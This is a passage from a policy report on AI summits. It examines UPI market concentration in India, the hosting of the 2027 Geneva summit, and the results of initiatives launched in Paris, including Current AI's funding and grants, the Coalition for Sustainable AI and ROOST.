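India's digital public infrastructure provides some evidence on whether wider access also spreads power. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is an open protocol for instant transfers between bank accounts. Different companies build apps on it, none of which owns the network, and a customer of one app can pay a customer of another.

*The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute essay by Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), uses UPI as a warning. The Indian government presents digital public infrastructure such as UPI as a challenge to the big technology companies, yet Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate UPI. The essay also criticizes digital public infrastructure more broadly, arguing that its promoters treat technical openness as if it automatically benefited the public, while people who depend on the systems for welfare often find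 them closed and hard to challenge.

The newest figures are in Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share cap* (2026). In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% of transactions and Google Pay 31.9%, or 77% together. Two years earlier they had 85.1%. Concentration is therefore falling, but slowly, and mostly because Google Pay has lost share, while PhonePe has lost only 2.6 percentage points.

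The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, decided in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30% of transactions, so at least four apps would have to share the market. It gave existing apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to the end of 2026. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard that a third extension was likely. Enforcement would be mild, since an app over the limit would have to stop signing up new users but could keep the ones it had.

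One reason for the delay is that merchants currently pay no fee on UPI payments. This presumably attracts shopkeepers, but it also leaves smaller apps without fee income to spend on winning customers, while Google and Walmart can afford to wait. The policy widened access, but it has probably also helped keep the market concentrated.

PhonePe's founder, Sameer Nigam, says his company's market share deters nobody, because 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join. His co-founder Rahul Chari adds that users can easily switch apps. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but they have a point, because someone who leaves PhonePe can still pay the same shops from the same bank account. That would not be true if PhonePe owned the network. UPI has given hundreds of millions of people access to digital payments and kept companies from setting the basic rules, but it has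 not spread the market among many firms. The body with the authority to do that keeps putting it off.

AI is a harder case than UPI. A national body runs the layer on which all UPI apps depend, but private companies own most of the equivalent layer in AI, the computing and the leading models. Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether India's AI start-ups will be more than "barnacles on the hull" of those companies. A start-up that builds a farming adviser on an American model might reach millions of farmers, but its supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. Cheaper access to other companies' models would not reduce that dependence. The open-source systems Modi called for would reduce it, as would the large language model he said India was building, if that model were good enough.

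### The handover to Geneva

Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June. The Swiss chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026) and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the plans.

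Swiss ministers have promised to keep India's main theme. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that government member Albert Rösti named developing countries' participation in AI as one of the questions Switzerland would press. Speaking for some forty countries at a UN meeting in July 2026, he also said that human rights must be a firm foundation for AI, a point the New Delhi text had left out. Swiss President Guy Parmelin returned to New Delhi in October and praised India for "amplifying underrepresented voices", according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*.

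Nothing obliges the Swiss to follow through. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no system for checking whether anyone kept the previous year's promises. They also expect fewer campaigners and academics from the Global South to reach Geneva unless someone makes a special effort. Alanoca and Okolo cite visas and the cost of one of the world's most expensive cities, and want support for the participants who need it most.

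## What did the initiatives launched in Paris deliver?

At a hearing on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, its chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, told French members of parliament that France would announce a foundation for public-interest AI, which became Current AI, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a voluntary group concerned with AI's effects on the environment. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the hearing, spoke of a foundation endowed with €2.5 billion over five years, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). The foundation actually started with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion.

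### Who pays for Current AI, and who runs it?

Press reports differ on who founded Current AI. Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, the software company Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and AI Collaborative. According to Fortune (2025), AI Collaborative belongs to the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder.

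The nine governments on a separate list of country partners are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. India is not on it, although Modi promised his full support at the end of the summit. According to the release, part of the $400 million came from "other leading governments", but no amounts are given. France put in €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total, according to The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026).

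Fundraising seems to have slowed after the launch. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives a target of $2.5 billion over five years, and the first $400 million is 16% of that. In July 2026, 17 months after the launch, The Next Web still put commitments at just over $400 million. At an even pace, commitments would have reached about $700 million by then, though donors to a new organisation often wait for results before giving more.

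It is harder to tell how much of this money has arrived. In a June 2026 job advertisement, *VP Programmes* (2026), Current AI says it has "already raised hundreds of millions". Neither that phrase nor the $400 million figure distinguishes money received from money pledged. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for openness about this kind of detail when Current AI began.

Her colleague Andrew Strait had thought much would depend on the board. Its chair is Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI and is also chief executive of AI Collaborative, according to the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques. AI Collaborative is one of the core funders. It is not unusual for a funder's head to chair a young charity, and AI Collaborative does not sell AI, but the arrangement gives it more influence than the other donors.

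Google's role is more awkward, because Current AI is meant to reduce people's dependence on companies like Google. Ayah Bdeir, who became chief executive in January 2026, answers that the backers are "not investors, they're funders" and expect no return. But a funder can still have influence, because it can decline to pay again if it dislikes what Current AI builds.

Bdeir previously led AI strategy at Mozilla and founded littleBits, which made snap-together electronics for children. In a podcast interview published by Graham in *Open Source Is Mischief*, she described Current AI as "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once" and admitted that this made it complicated to run. In June 2026 the organisation said it was still "in start-up mode". It was looking for someone to lead its grant-making and required experience running programmes or grants worth at least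 €100 million a year.

### Two products and four grants

Current AI launched with three areas of work: wider access to good data, open tools, and accountability through audits and public engagement. Bdeir has since organized the work by method as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants to people who make public-interest technology, builds some of it with partners, and connects projects that would otherwise run separately. Its goal is a complete open "stack", meaning every layer of an AI system from chips to apps.

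The first thing Current AI built was Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. It developed the device with Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology unit. According to Rest of World, the partners planned to publish the full designs and instructions so that anyone could write an application for the device or load other models onto it.

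Suno Sutra avoids one of the problems that Nyalleng Moorosi raised about public AI, its dependence on rented cloud computing. A farmer can ask the device about a diseased plant without using a data centre, and her question stays on the device. However, only fairly small models fit on such a device, and they cannot do everything that large ones can. Open designs will also help few farmers unless somebody makes the device cheaply and repairs it.

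Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot, followed in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled it in seven weeks, each supplying a part such as the model, the safety tools or the computing power. That speed suggests that much of an open alternative already existed in pieces. It is weaker evidence that people will use the chatbot, because commercial chatbots are often free too and have far more money behind them. Current AI has also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build shared open systems for Japanese and for languages of the Global South that the large models cover poorly.

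The first grants came in June 2026, 16 months after the launch, when Current AI gave $3.2 million to four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The audit tools are closest to what Abeba Birhane had wanted from public-interest AI. The other projects mostly widen access to AI or give communities more control over it.

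Bdeir traces the cultural part of this work to a dinner invitation. She asked an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the meal that breaks the Ramadan fast, and got orange hummus, tiny portions and no water on the table. She spent most of a day trying to find out why, and blames training images that reflect Western ideas of the Middle East. She also objects to large companies building multilingual models to expand their market "regardless of consent or context", as she told TechCrunch. For some Indigenous languages, missionary Bible translations became training data before the communities had agreed.

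Bdeir concedes that none of the four grantees has fully solved the question of who owns the data, which is hard for any open project. Publishing recordings of a community's language openly helps large companies as well as local developers, but a community that keeps the recordings inside its territory to stay in control gives up much of the benefit of sharing. Current AI is funding both approaches, which seems sensible while nobody knows which works better.

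### How much is $400 million?

The first grants come to 0.8% of the commitments, which is a rough measure of how quickly Current AI has given out money. The figure leaves out salaries and the engineering behind the two products, and Current AI may never have had $400 million to spend, because donors often pay large commitments in instalments. A new funder could also raise its percentage by giving money quickly to the wrong people. Still, civil-society groups had praised Current AI for offering money when other initiatives did not, and most of those groups had received none by the middle of 2026.

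The commitments are less than 0.5% of the €109 billion of private investment announced for France that week. This comparison is a poor guide to what Current AI can achieve, because most of the larger sum was for data centres, which Current AI does not build, and other projects from which investors expect a return. A set of recordings in a neglected language costs far less than a data centre, and once it exists anyone can copy it for almost nothing.

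The comparison does show that Current AI cannot buy computing power on anything like the companies' scale. It has to borrow or share it, as it did for Alpha Chat, or use models small enough for a handheld device. Asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." This is a good defence of a language dataset or an audit tool, but a poor one of a complete stack that starts with chips, which are expensive to design and even more expensive to make. The $2.5 billion target also suggests that Current AI itself thinks scale matters.

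Other public spending is a fairer comparison than private investment. In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the French member of parliament Valentin mentions a further €655 million for AI, announced in June 2026 under the state investment plan France 2030. That is more than six times what France gave to the public-interest partnership it had launched. Bouverot had been open about these priorities before the summit, telling parliament that France had the clear economic aim of putting itself and Europe "on the world map of AI".

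### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

Bouverot also told parliament that the coalition would deal with AI's impact on work and the environment. It covered only the environment when France launched it six days later with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for digital technologies).

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. In the same release, the minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, put the number at "more than 80", while the UN version gives over 100. The counts probably differ because partners were still joining. The first members included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, as well as IBM, Mistral, Baidu and several data centre operators. They did not include Amazon, Google,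 Meta or Microsoft, which run many of the world's largest data centres.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI has grown since its launch. The launch release lists 82 organisations besides ten governments. By June 2026 the coalition listed about 150, with 14 governments. The four new governments are India, Cyprus, Italy and Kosovo. Britain has supported the coalition from the start, although it refused to sign the Paris Statement.

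Joining does not seem to require much. The members now include a preparatory school in South Korea and a Slovenian university's faculty of tourism, neither of which can have much influence over data centres. The launch release includes no emissions target or reporting requirement, so a company could join and remain in good standing without changing anything.

The coalition's most substantial early work was on measurement. More than 30 public and private partners drew up a roadmap for standards on AI's environmental impact, with guidelines for assessing it and a plan for cooperation between the three main international standards bodies in the field. Companies can currently count different things when they report this impact. One might report only the electricity its model uses to answer questions, while another also includes the electricity for training, the water for cooling and the manufacture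 of the chips. The second company's model can look more polluting even if it is cleaner, and customers cannot tell which is cleaner from the reported figures.

Several related projects started around the time of the summit. The International Telecommunication Union set up a working group to test how much energy different AI tasks use, and the UN Environment Programme prepared advice on buying efficient data-centre services. The French government also promoted AI Energy Score, which compares the energy efficiency of more than 200 models. This comes close to the public ranking that experts asked for in the consultation before the summit. They also asked for mandatory efficiency standards, but none followed.

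### Voluntary measures or binding limits?

Access Now objected that the coalition was non-binding and had no funding, and AlgorithmWatch thought it was window-dressing. More than 100 civil-society groups signed a rival statement, *Within Bounds*, which starts from limits instead of measurement. They wanted the AI industry to stop relying on fossil fuels and to keep its computing within what the planet can sustain. They also wanted companies to publish their environmental impact, and people living near data centres to have a say in whether they are built.

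The two approaches differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas company, has joined the coalition since its launch. Energy suppliers know what powers the data centres, so a group that wants common measurements has reason to include them, but one seeking an end to fossil fuels would be unlikely to start by inviting an oil company.

The coalition's founders argued that AI's environmental effects should have the same standing in international discussion as its security and ethics, and that this required companies, researchers and governments to work together. France had already tried the voluntary approach at home with its framework for "frugal AI", a standard published in June 2024 and written with more than 100 companies, associations, researchers and public bodies.

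There is also a practical argument for a voluntary approach. Companies hold most of the data on how much electricity and water their systems use, and a government cannot enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. A voluntary group can also bring together firms such as Nvidia and Baidu, whose countries would never agree on a treaty. But companies that help to write a standard have an interest in one that makes them look good, and even a good standard does not oblige anyone to use less energy. A standard's value depends largely on whether governments later write it into law or purchasing rules.

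The coalition's launch release and membership list do not show that any member has reported more or emitted less because it joined. The coalition may still have had an effect, but growth in membership is not evidence of one. Even a fall in a member's emissions would be hard to credit to the coalition, because the French ministry says the partners already had "a history of working on" the subject. The companies most willing to join were probably going to make some effort anyway. A convincing test would compare what members published before and after they joined with what similar companies outside the group published over the same period.

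### ROOST, the Paris Charter and other launches

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that makes free, open-source software for keeping online platforms safe, especially for children. Google, OpenAI, Discord and the games company Roblox were among its founding partners, and it started with about $27 million. In October 2025, OpenAI released open models, developed with ROOST's help, that sort posts and messages according to a platform's own written rules.

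ROOST is the kind of open project that Strait thought could make the market more equal, because the biggest platforms have had their own moderation tools for years, while a small forum or game studio usually cannot afford to build them. ROOST's tools address harmful content but do little about the other present-day harms that concerned the rights groups, such as state surveillance or discrimination in welfare systems.

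The French government also listed a security ranking of AI systems and a new definition of "open weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such a definition is useful because developers often call a model open when they have published only part of it. At the hearing before the summit, Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry, said the Chinese company DeepSeek's model was not purely open source because the company had not released all its data.

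The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest is a declaration of principles by France and a few other governments. It is separate from the Paris Statement. The charter has no budget or enforcement mechanism of its own, so its practical effect depends on what the signatories fund elsewhere, including through Current AI.
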